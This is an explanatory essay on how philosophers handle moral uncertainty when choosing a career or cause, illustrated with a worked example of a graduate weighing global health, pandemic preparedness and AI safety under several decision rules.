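# Handling moral uncertainty when choosing causes and careers

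## What moral uncertainty is and whether it should affect a choice

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman with £20 to spend. She knows how many children the money would protect from malaria if she bought bed nets, but she doesn't know whether she may spend it on dinner instead, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. Catholic theologians wrote at length about similar doubts between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Modern philosophers took up the subject late, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted only one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at any length.

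Moral uncertainty matters to people who choose a career for the good it will do, because the ranking of causes often depends on unsettled moral questions. Philosophers have variously proposed that such people act on the view they find most plausible, average over the views, adopt a compromise that imagined advocates of each view would reach by bargaining, or divide their resources among the views. A few philosophers hold that moral uncertainty should make no difference to what anyone does.

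### A graduate's choice

A graduate might have to choose between global health, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Some of her doubts are empirical, such as how likely such a catastrophe is and whether one more researcher could make it less likely. Even with all the evidence she could want on these points, she might not know whether people who will live centuries from now, if humanity survives, count in the way that people alive today do. On the total view they do, because an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On a rival view, only present people count, and a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to them.

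Her credence in a view is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has credence 0.6 in the view that only present people count and 0.4 in the total view, and that the options have the choiceworthiness shown below.

| Option | Only present people count (credence 0.6) | Total view (credence 0.4) |
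|---|---|---|
| Global health | 10 | 0 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 7 | 70 |
| AI safety | 0 | 100 |

The scores already include her best guesses about the facts, so her only remaining doubt is moral. Zero marks the option a view ranks lowest, which can still have value. For example, AI safety work might well save people alive today, and the total view gives full weight to the lives that global health work saves. Only the gaps between scores within a column are meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius, where the zero is a convention. The example also stipulates that ten points in one column matter as much as ten points in the other. Whether they do is a separate question, called intertheoretic comparison.

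The word "should" has at least two senses, as a medical case shows. A doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Each disease has a drug that cures it completely but kills a patient who has the other one. A third drug almost cures both. In one sense, the doctor should give whichever drug will in fact cure the patient. But she can't tell which that is, and guessing would be reckless. So in another sense, which depends on what she believes, she should give the third drug.

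MacAskill and colleagues extend this second sense to moral doubt. They call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person, with the same options and beliefs, would prefer it. In their version of the case, the doctor has one dose and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The full dose would bring the human to 50 points of welfare or the chimpanzee to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the dose is then slightly wrong on both views, while giving it all to one patient is right on one view and very wrong on the other. Most people will feel that she should split it, even though she is certain that some other choice is morally better. Pandemic preparedness also ranks second on both views in the graduate's table.

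### My favorite theory

The simplest rule, which philosophers call "my favorite theory", is to act on the moral theory in which one has the most credence. Todd (2021), in *Moral uncertainty*, written for the career advisers 80,000 Hours, calls it common, and it fits the way people call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. The graduate's favorite theory is the one on which only present people count, so she goes into global health, and her credence of 0.4 in the total view does not affect her choice.

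Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014. Its main attraction is that it needs no intertheoretic comparisons. Moral theories have no built-in common scale, and a person who follows her favorite theory never has to invent one. Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule, unlike many of its rivals, is safe from value pumps, which are series of choices that a person accepts one at a time and that together leave her worse off by her own standards. They repaired some smaller faults too. For example, if the favorite theory ranks two options equally, the next most credible theory breaks the tie.

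One objection is that the rule ignores stakes. By choosing global health over pandemic preparedness, the graduate gains 3 points on the view she favors and loses 70 on the other, though the odds favor her view by only three to two. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, gives a starker case: someone 51% confident that an abortion would be slightly better than the alternative, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous, would have to choose the abortion. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection assumes the very comparisons the rule was meant to avoid. Unless points on one theory can be compared with points on another, nobody can say that 70 outweighs 3. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already doubt that such comparisons make sense.

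The other objection is that the rule's result depends on how we count theories. Suppose the graduate notices that her favorite view is two views, which differ over how much extra weight the worst-off deserve. Both rank global health first, and she has credence 0.3 in each. The total view, at 0.4, is now her favorite, so under the rule she should go into AI safety, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything that bears on her choice.

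To prevent this, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a test: treat two theories as one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This removes the arbitrariness, but MacAskill and colleagues show that it can require someone to follow a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. Imagine someone almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but unsure exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. Any two versions might disagree in some rare case, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then her favorite theory, and she must follow it even when all 98 versions agree that she should do something else.

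Gustafsson replies that this example is persuasive for one of two reasons. It may rely on the idea that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule is open to value pumps. Or it may rely on a feeling that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and my favorite theory can use it. The second point is fair, but what my favorite theory recommends then depends on which grouping is the natural one. Gustafsson mentions the philosopher Christian Tarsney's proposal to group theories whose values can be compared with one another and follow the most plausible group. That brings back some of the comparisons that my favorite theory was meant to avoid.

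Gustafsson nevertheless gave up the rule, for a different reason. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in each of two theories and know that a new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which. You will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory you have come to favor and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My favorite theory always selects the first option. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will point to it, so the expected value of following the rule is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the other option yields 4. The result is the same if the second theory is true. The rule therefore commits you to a plan that is worse on both theories, and showing this requires no comparison of values across theories. The example is odd in that the argument changes the options as well as the credences, but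 Gustafsson builds a more complex case without that feature.

### The case against counting moral doubt

My favorite theory at least lets the graduate's moral beliefs steer her. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, denies that they should. She gives the name "uncertaintism" to the position that how a person should act depends on her credences in moral views, and she argues against it from what it implies about blame:

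1. If uncertaintism is true, then what a person should do, given her whole state of mind, depends on her moral credences.
2. Certainty is the limiting case of credence. So someone who is certain of a false moral view should, in this sense, do what that view requires.
3. A person deserves blame for an act only if, in this same sense, she should not have done it.
4. So if uncertaintism is true, people who do wrong in the certainty that morality requires it deserve no blame for what they do.
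5. Some of them do deserve blame.
6. So uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the third step with the example of a woman who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Given what she believed, she did as she should have, and she is blameless. For the fifth step, Harman gives the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. On Harman's account, the cases differ because the wife doesn't know she is poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows he is killing innocent people. She holds that people deserve blame when they care too little about what in fact matters morally, whatever they believe matters.

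Harman rejects the natural reply that Max is to blame only for reaching his belief, presumably through carelessness. She thinks this reply understates how serious the killings are and how hard ethics is. Max may have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him, and concluded that everyone else had fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

Harman's own position, which she calls actualism, lets uncertainty about the facts, but not about morality, affect what a person should do. A police officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is standing behind the targets should not fire. Harman contrasts this with a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he gives 10% credence to the claim that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough,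 an uncertaintist who weighs stakes must say that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused. Under actualism, the graduate's choice depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe but not on her 0.6 to 0.4 split between moral views. If the total view is true, and if morality requires the best option, she should go into AI safety, however doubtful she finds that view.

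Brian Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering people's motives. He holds that there is no such wrong as moral recklessness, and that a person who tried to avoid it would have an unattractive motive, which he calls "moral fetishism". She would care about doing right as such, when she ought to care about her friends, her promises and other people's suffering. Weatherson calls his position the "extreme view" that moral risk never needs to enter into a decision.

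Hedden is more tentative. He finds three reasons for wanting a belief-relative "ought": the facts are often out of reach, people need guidance they can use, and ignorance of the facts usually excuses wrongdoing. He doubts that these reasons carry over to moral ignorance. If people can know the basic moral truths by reflection alone, then those truths are not out of the graduate's reach in the way that the facts are out of reach for a doctor without a diagnosis. And her wish for guidance may only show that she should think harder, which the true moral theory will often require anyway. This last point is least convincing when a choice can't wait. Hedden grants that someone who must act now may have to decide and leave the thinking for later, and a graduate with a job offer is in roughly that position.

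### Replies, and what each side must accept

The fetishism charge is the easier one to answer. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a good person can care both about other people's suffering and about whether she is acting rightly. Without the second concern, it is hard to see why a change in her moral beliefs would change what she does. They add that Weatherson allows a person to hold back from an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. Someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty can then weigh the two by her credences, so the problem of moral uncertainty remains, restated in terms of particular values. Hedden, who agrees with the critics on the main point, also suspects that Harman overstates the fetishism objection.

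Blame is a harder question. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Harman that being certain does not by itself excuse anyone. They think their doctor has an excuse because she considered all the evidence and arguments and still could not tell which act was right. Harman would answer that a person who believes a wrong act is required already cares too little about whatever makes it wrong. They reject this because they think someone who has tried her best to find what makes an act wrong, and failed, has done all that anyone can expect of her. Others may still criticize her from the outside for holding false beliefs, but that is different from blaming her.

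So they must either deny that the reflective Max can have done his best or grant him some excuse. Denying it is awkward, because their own first argument for moral humility is that ethics is hard and honest effort often goes wrong. Granting him an excuse is the commitment that Harman says uncertaintists have failed to acknowledge.

Andrew Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, tries to avoid that commitment. He makes the relevant "should" depend on epistemic probabilities instead of the agent's own credences. People refer to these probabilities when they say "there's a slight chance that it will rain" and not "I have a slight credence in rain", and they can differ from the agent's credences. The father gives 10% credence to the claim about women's proper role, but the chance that it is true is about zero, so Sepielli's view does not imply that he should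 break his promise. Sepielli adds that in giving this figure he is expressing his own credences. This is a drawback, because a critic who gives the total view almost no chance could argue in the same way that the graduate was never right to weigh it.

Harman expects uncertaintists to retreat to an "ought" that depends only on moral beliefs, and she calls that "ought" uninteresting. She compares it to asking what a woman should believe about the age of the earth if she considered only the word of a man who says it is 6,000 years old and ignored what she knows of the scientists. Sepielli answers that although some selections of beliefs are arbitrary, this one is not. An agent who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only make her best try, and the probabilities of the various moral views determine what that try is. "Do what the true theory requires"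 can't be the graduate's best try, because it leaves her as unsure as before. Sepielli concedes that one kind of rightness depends on the facts as she sees them plus the true moral theory, while another depends on the probabilities of moral theories. When the two conflict, he thinks there is no answer to what is right overall.

Weatherson also raises a regress objection. A graduate who is unsure between two moral views will probably be unsure whether to follow the view she finds more likely or to weigh the stakes, and then unsure how to handle that doubt as well. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people cannot have infinitely many levels of doubt, so the regress ends somewhere. Sepielli argues that competing higher-level rules may give the same answer before then. He is much more confident that stakes should count than that they shouldn't. He would therefore count them if he followed the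 likelier approach, and also if he weighed the stakes of the two approaches, provided that those stakes were about equal. Such agreement becomes harder to find as the number of options and rules grows.

Actualism also faces objections. Suppose a diner would enjoy foie gras and vegetable risotto equally, and thinks that animals probably don't matter morally but might. The risotto is the better choice if animals matter and no worse if they don't. MacAskill and colleagues think she would plainly be making some kind of mistake if she ordered the foie gras. Weatherson's position implies that she makes no mistake if animals in fact don't matter. Actualism also implies that there is a right answer for the graduate and that her doubts don't change it, but she still has to pick a job. Sepielli assumes that the critics themselves weigh the chances as he does when they are in doubt about a serious moral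 question.

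## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The usual way to make both credences and stakes count is to average over the theories. You take an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, multiply it by your credence in that theory, and add up the products:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is your credence in theory T₁, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A if T₁ is true, and EC(A) is the option's expected choiceworthiness. The rule is to choose the option with the highest EC.

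For the graduate, global health gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, pandemic preparedness gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 70 = 32.2, and AI safety gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. She should therefore go into AI safety, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the worst of her three options.

### The analogy with empirical uncertainty

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as empirical uncertainty. The standard theory of choice under empirical uncertainty is expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Nobody thinks that uncertainty about biology, the weather and elections each needs its own theory of choice, so they argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

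MacAskill and Ord argue that we can assign probabilities to necessary truths and act on them. Their example is a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is necessarily what it is, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for the bet. This answers the objection that moral uncertainty is different because moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so that there is a real chance of rain tomorrow but no real chance that utilitarianism is true.

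MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to put great effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. MacAskill and Ord find this implication bizarre, but Harman has to accept it because she thinks that only doubt about the facts should affect what a person does.

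The argument does not depend on every detail of expected utility theory. If we should give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes when handling empirical risk, MacAskill and Ord would do the same with moral risk.

If the analogy holds, it should also cover doubts about what is good for oneself, but Weatherson thinks it fails there. His example is Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob won't enjoy the art, but he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit would take time Bob could enjoy in some other way. They think that if he had two equally long routes home, and one went past fine buildings, he should take that one.

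Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, raises a deeper objection. Decision theory usually concerns how a person can best achieve her own ends, whatever they are. The graduate's ends don't appear in the formula above, because every number comes from a moral theory. Makins would keep the formula but have the graduate score each job by how much she would want it if the theory were true. The scores would then be comparable, because they would all measure one person's desires. But a graduate who would care little about future people, even if she were convinced that they mattered, would give AI safety a low score under the total view. MacAskill and Ord can answer that they are asking what a morally conscientious person would prefer, and that such a person's preferences would follow the strength of her moral reasons.

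### Comparing stakes across theories

Multiplying every score in one column of the graduate's table by the same number can change her choice. The example has so far assumed that one point on the total view is worth one point on the view that only present people count. If it is worth *k* points instead, the expected scores are 6 for global health, 4.2 + 28*k* for pandemic preparedness and 40*k* for AI safety. AI safety scores highest if *k* is above 0.35, pandemic preparedness if *k* is between about 0.064 and 0.35, and global health if *k* is below about 0.064.

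Skeptics doubt that anything could determine *k*. If a moral theory ranks all options, including gambles, its ranking can show that one gap between options is twice as large as another. But each theory's unit of measurement is arbitrary, and nothing in either theory links its unit to the other's.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are still obvious, especially when two theories disagree only about who counts. In one of their examples, which matches the graduate's case, a utilitarian who counts only present people and a utilitarian who accepts the total view agree about every choice that affects only present people. It is therefore natural to treat benefits to present people as equally important on both views. If the graduate's two views fit this example, and both columns measure those benefits in the same unit, then *k* is 1 and she should choose AI safety. AI safety's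 100-point lead on the total view is what remains after subtracting global health's 10-point lead on the first view, so AI safety must do 110 points more good for future people than global health does.

Other pairs of theories have no such link. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life. A utilitarian values each person's extra years at 9. A prioritarian might value a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, the prioritarian values each person's gain at 1 (from √16 to √25), so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, the gain is about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit seems to equal more than sixteen utilitarian ones. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the theories may well have no common unit.

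### Choosing without a common scale

For theories that give meaningful scores but can't be compared with each other, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization, which they call "variance voting". It rescales each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, and then takes the expectation as before. In the graduate's table, the total view's scores are spread ten times as widely as the other view's, so she divides them by ten. The expected scores are then proportional to 6 for global health, 7 for pandemic preparedness and 4 for AI safety, so pandemic preparedness ranks first.

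The aim is to give equally credible theories "equal say". A theory that scores all options the same can't influence a choice, and a theory's influence grows as its scores spread further apart. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures this spread.

Ted Lockhart earlier proposed giving every theory the same best and worst scores instead. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide all acts into two classes. They imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. Under Lockhart's proposal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as that outcome is on the first. She therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and this would still be true if her credence in the second theory were a million times smaller.

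MacAskill and colleagues equalize variance only when there is no answer to how much is really at stake on one theory compared with another. They don't think equal variance measures those stakes. If the graduate is undecided between two forms of utilitarianism, dividing by ten would imply that saving a child from malaria matters a tenth as much if future people count too. By the book's own standard, this graduate should not normalize. The method is for someone whose alternative to the total view is, for example, a theory of rights that shares no unit with it.

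Under this method, losing an option the graduate wasn't going to take can also change what she should choose. If AI safety jobs disappeared, she should switch from pandemic preparedness to global health. This is because the view with more credence always prevails when only two options remain and each view's scores are given equal spread. She could avoid this by measuring the spread over all conceivable options, but nobody can do that in practice. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this oddity and say they aren't sure how serious it is.

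Some theories only rank options. On Kant's theory, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it is impossible to say by how much. For such theories they use a voting method, the Borda Rule. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and its total is the sum of these scores weighted by credence in each theory. If the graduate had only the two rankings, global health would get 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, pandemic preparedness would get 0, and AI safety would get −0.4.

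| Option | Scores comparable as given | Scores rescaled to equal spread | Rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 6 | 6 | **0.4** |
| Pandemic preparedness | 32.2 | **7** | 0 |
| AI safety | **40** | 4 | −0.4 |

Each method selects a different career from the same credences and rankings. The choice of method is supposed to depend on what kind of theories she has credence in, so she has to determine that before she calculates anything.

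In his book review *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) asks whether the rule needs to be extended to theories that only rank options. He suggests making those theories more precise instead, as is natural when a moral claim is too vague to act on. This would make the rule simpler. But if Kant's theory really contains no quantities, adding them would replace it with a different theory, and the graduate's credence was in the original.

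### Large populations and extinction risk

In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord apply the rule to theories about how to compare the goodness of outcomes with different numbers of people. They assume that a person has some credence in several such theories and that the theories' values are comparable. They conclude that as the number of lives at stake grows, the rule increasingly favors the option that is best on the total view or on a critical-level view, even if the person's credence in these views is low. A critical-level view is a variant of the total view on which adding a person makes the world better only if that person's wellbeing is above a certain level.

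These views come to dominate because their stakes grow in proportion to the number of people who might exist, while the stakes on many rival views do not. If only present people count, for example, extinction can't be worse than the loss of everyone now alive, however many people would have lived later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a career in global health would save 1,000 people, and a career in AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the AI safety career saves eight of them in expectation. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, each as good as a present one, then on the total view that career saves another 100,000 lives in expectation. A 1% credence in the total view is then enough to favor AI safety, because 1% of 100,000 is 1,000, and the global health career saves only 992 more present people.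 With a hundred times as many future lives, a credence of 0.01% is enough.

The result depends on how good those lives would be. Suppose she has equal credence in the total view and in a view with a critical level of 10, measured in the same units of wellbeing. The expected value of adding a life with wellbeing *w* is 0.5*w* + 0.5(*w* − 10), or *w* − 5, so her effective critical level is 5. If she expected most future lives to fall below that level, the same large numbers would count against preventing extinction.

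The result also depends on how value is compared across theories. Hedden considers a person who divides her credence between the total view and the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. If one unit of average wellbeing counts the same as one unit of total wellbeing, the rule requires her to increase the population unless her credence in the total view is below about one in twelve billion. Hedden calls this crazy, but MacAskill and colleagues report that Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept such conclusions.

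But matching the units this way treats the two views as agreeing about a world that contains only one person. If she instead treated them as agreeing about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would decide almost every real choice. MacAskill and Ord say there may be no plausible way to compare these two theories, in which case the rule does not apply. The argument for reducing extinction risk is therefore stronger when the rival view counts only present people, because that comparison is natural.

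### Fanaticism

In the extinction example, the credence in the total view needed to favor AI safety falls as the number of future people rises. Suppose the graduate is 99% sure that only present people count and gives the remaining 1% to the total view, on which AI safety scores 10,000. Leaving pandemic preparedness aside, AI safety gets 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 and global health gets 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so she would choose her career based on a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. The same would happen at any credence in the total view above about one in a thousand, or about one in ten thousand if AI safety scored 100,000.

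Infinite stakes create an even more serious problem. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of infinite value and some chance of infinite disvalue, so the options' expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule cannot rank them.

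Their main reply is that empirical uncertainty raises the same problem. Nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and expected utility theory has trouble with that possibility too. A solution for empirical uncertainty should also work for moral uncertainty.

This is a good defense of the analogy, but it doesn't help the graduate choose. MacAskill and Ord concede that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. The standard proposal is to set upper and lower limits on choiceworthiness, but MacAskill and colleagues say this makes decisions depend oddly on facts about the past and gives bizarre advice near the limits. The graduate may also be worse off than someone facing an empirical risk. An engineer can often use accident records to tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. The graduate has no comparable record for moral theories,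 yet her choice could depend on a difference that large.

They have two further replies about absolutist theories. Perhaps such theories only rank options, in which case the Borda Rule applies and small credences no longer dominate. Or perhaps Doug should treat the two theories as agreeing about how bad a lie is, but not about how good it is to save a life. The absolutist theory would then attach only infinitesimal importance to saving lives. If Doug gives this comparison even a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives to absolutism, he should lie under the rule. Neither reply helps the graduate, because the total view gives finite scores and its agreement with her other view about present people already supplies a natural comparison. One motive for using bargaining between the views instead of averaging them is to escape this result.

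### The value of moral information

The graduate could also try to reduce her uncertainty before choosing. MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information as decision theorists measure the value of a weather forecast, by subtracting the expected value of choosing without it from the expected value of choosing with it. Their term "information" covers anything that should change a person's moral beliefs, including arguments and experiences.

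On her original scores, the graduate expects 40 if she chooses now. Suppose she could first learn for certain which view is true. She has a 0.6 chance of learning that only present people count, choosing global health and getting 10. She has a 0.4 chance of learning that the total view is true, choosing AI safety and getting 100. She would then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, so the information is worth 6 points. If every year of a forty-year career does equal good, she should be willing to spend up to 6/46 of it, or about five years, finding out.

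The figure is even larger in the book's own example. Another Sophie can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. She should become a lawyer if she has to choose now, but she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career learning the answer. That is the maximum, and a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs. MacAskill and colleagues add that people often do the most good late in their careers, so a delayed start sacrifices more good than the calculation suggests.

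No study of ethics will make anyone certain, and the value of an inquiry falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the graduate's inquiry would point to the true view 90% of the time, whichever view that is, it is worth about 2.6 points instead of 6. If it pointed to the view that only present people count, she should choose pandemic preparedness over global health, because she would still have about 7% credence in the total view. At 75% reliability, the inquiry is worth 0.15 points. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because she would choose AI safety whatever she learned.

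The value of studying ethics depends on how reliable the study is, but nobody can check philosophers' conclusions against a list of moral facts. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's views and how much difference the changes made. They acknowledge Tarsney's objection that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. They answer that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, and that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo probably make most people too slow to revise their moral beliefs.

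## Bargaining, dividing resources and moral trade

The graduate will remain unsure about some ethical questions however long she studies them, and if she averages across moral views, her choice of career may depend on a view she finds very unlikely. Several philosophers have instead looked for a compromise between the views, modeled on deals between people with different aims.

### Bargaining between theories

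Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each moral theory as if it were a person negotiating over what the graduate will do, with more bargaining power the more credence she has in it. The model needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome that would follow if the theories reached no agreement. An option is acceptable only if every theory ranks it at least as high as that point. Among the acceptable options, the model selects the one with the largest value of

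N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here d₁ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point according to theory T₁, and p₁ is the graduate's credence in that theory. The formula raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the graduate's credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, a version of John Nash's 1950 solution in which the parties can have unequal weights.

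Suppose the disagreement point has the worst available score on each view, which is zero in both columns of the graduate's table. Global health and AI safety then each get a product of zero, because each scores zero on one of the views. Pandemic preparedness gets 7^0.6 × 70^0.4, or about 17.6. The model also includes lotteries between options, but none does better here, so she should go into pandemic preparedness. The answer would be the same at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7 in the view that only present people count, because pandemic preparedness has 70% of the top score on each view.

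If global health and AI safety were her only options, the best choice under the model would be a lottery between them. A lottery with probability *q* of global health is worth 10*q* on the first view and 100(1 − *q*) on the second, and the product (10*q*)^0.6 × (100(1 − *q*))^0.4 is largest when *q* is 0.6. She should therefore give global health a 60% chance and AI safety a 40% chance, matching her credences.

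None of this requires an intertheoretic comparison, because multiplying all the total view's scores by a thousand multiplies every option's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if she splits a theory with credence 0.6 into two identical theories with credence 0.3 each. The model is less prone to fanaticism than averaging. Averaging could lead the graduate to choose AI safety even if she had only 1% credence in the total view, but bargaining between AI safety and global health would give her a 99% chance of going into global health.

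### Two weak points

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if the talks fail, and the people involved can usually work out what that would be. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact determines their disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the worst score on each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of determining the choice equals the decision-maker's credence in it.

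The choice between them can change the result. For the graduate, the dictator lottery is worth 6 on the first view and 40 on the total view. Pandemic preparedness improves on it by 1 point on the first view and 30 on the total view. Adding a small chance of global health would increase the first view's gain by a large proportion and reduce the total view's gain only modestly, so the solution becomes a lottery with about a 12% chance of global health and an 88% chance of pandemic preparedness.

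Some disagreement points even bring fanaticism back, because a theory on which failure to agree would be terrible has a weak bargaining position. For example, suppose the graduate with 1% credence in the total view can choose only between global health and AI safety. If the disagreement point scored 0 on the total view and below −990 on the view she is 99% sure of, she would choose AI safety with certainty under the model.

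The other weak point is that the result depends on whether she bargains over her decisions one at a time or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has credence 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in commonsense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on reducing extinction risk. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and funding the extinction risk work is much better than helping the homeless. Under commonsense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, and killing the one is much worse.

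If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the model has her flip a coin for each. She then has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving to the homeless, which is far worse according to both theories than letting two die and reducing extinction risk. If she treats them as one decision with four options, the model selects the better combination, and each theory determines the choice that matters more according to that theory. But nobody can bargain over a lifetime of decisions at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to decide which ones to group together.

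Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also dislike how the model handles lotteries. If the value of money is proportional to the amount under each theory, then splitting a charity budget 60:40 is as good, according to the model, as staking the whole budget on a 60:40 lottery. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, namely one that uses variance normalization or a similar method. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better. Both objections are still in the published paper, so the milder verdict doesn't mean that they found an answer to them.

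### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

Someone with money to give away can compromise more simply by dividing it. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an investment banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that favors global health charities and 0.4 in one that favors helping future generations by fighting climate change. Many people would find it natural for her to split her donations 60:40, a response Lloyd calls Proportionality.

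Averaging rarely supports a proportional split. Suppose each theory implies that a dollar does five times as much good in the cause it favors as in the other. If *h*% of the money goes to global health, the expected choiceworthiness of the split is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*. She should therefore give everything to global health, which scores 340, compared with 308 for the proportional split.

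In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) take the appeal of splitting resources as evidence against averaging. They think a rule for moral uncertainty should select the best compromise between theories rather than the best gamble, as averaging does. They also see the doubts about intertheoretic comparisons as a reason not to treat moral uncertainty like empirical uncertainty.

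One worry is that splitting is only a habit. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while investors offered the reverse often put four fifths into stocks, which can't be a sensible response to risk. He replies that his intuition about donations holds up on reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but that won't persuade readers whose intuition fades.

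### Worldview diversification

The best-known example of such splitting is "worldview diversification", the policy of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A worldview here is a set of moral values and ways of judging evidence that favors certain causes, so the policy covers empirical as well as moral uncertainty. The organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still follows the policy.

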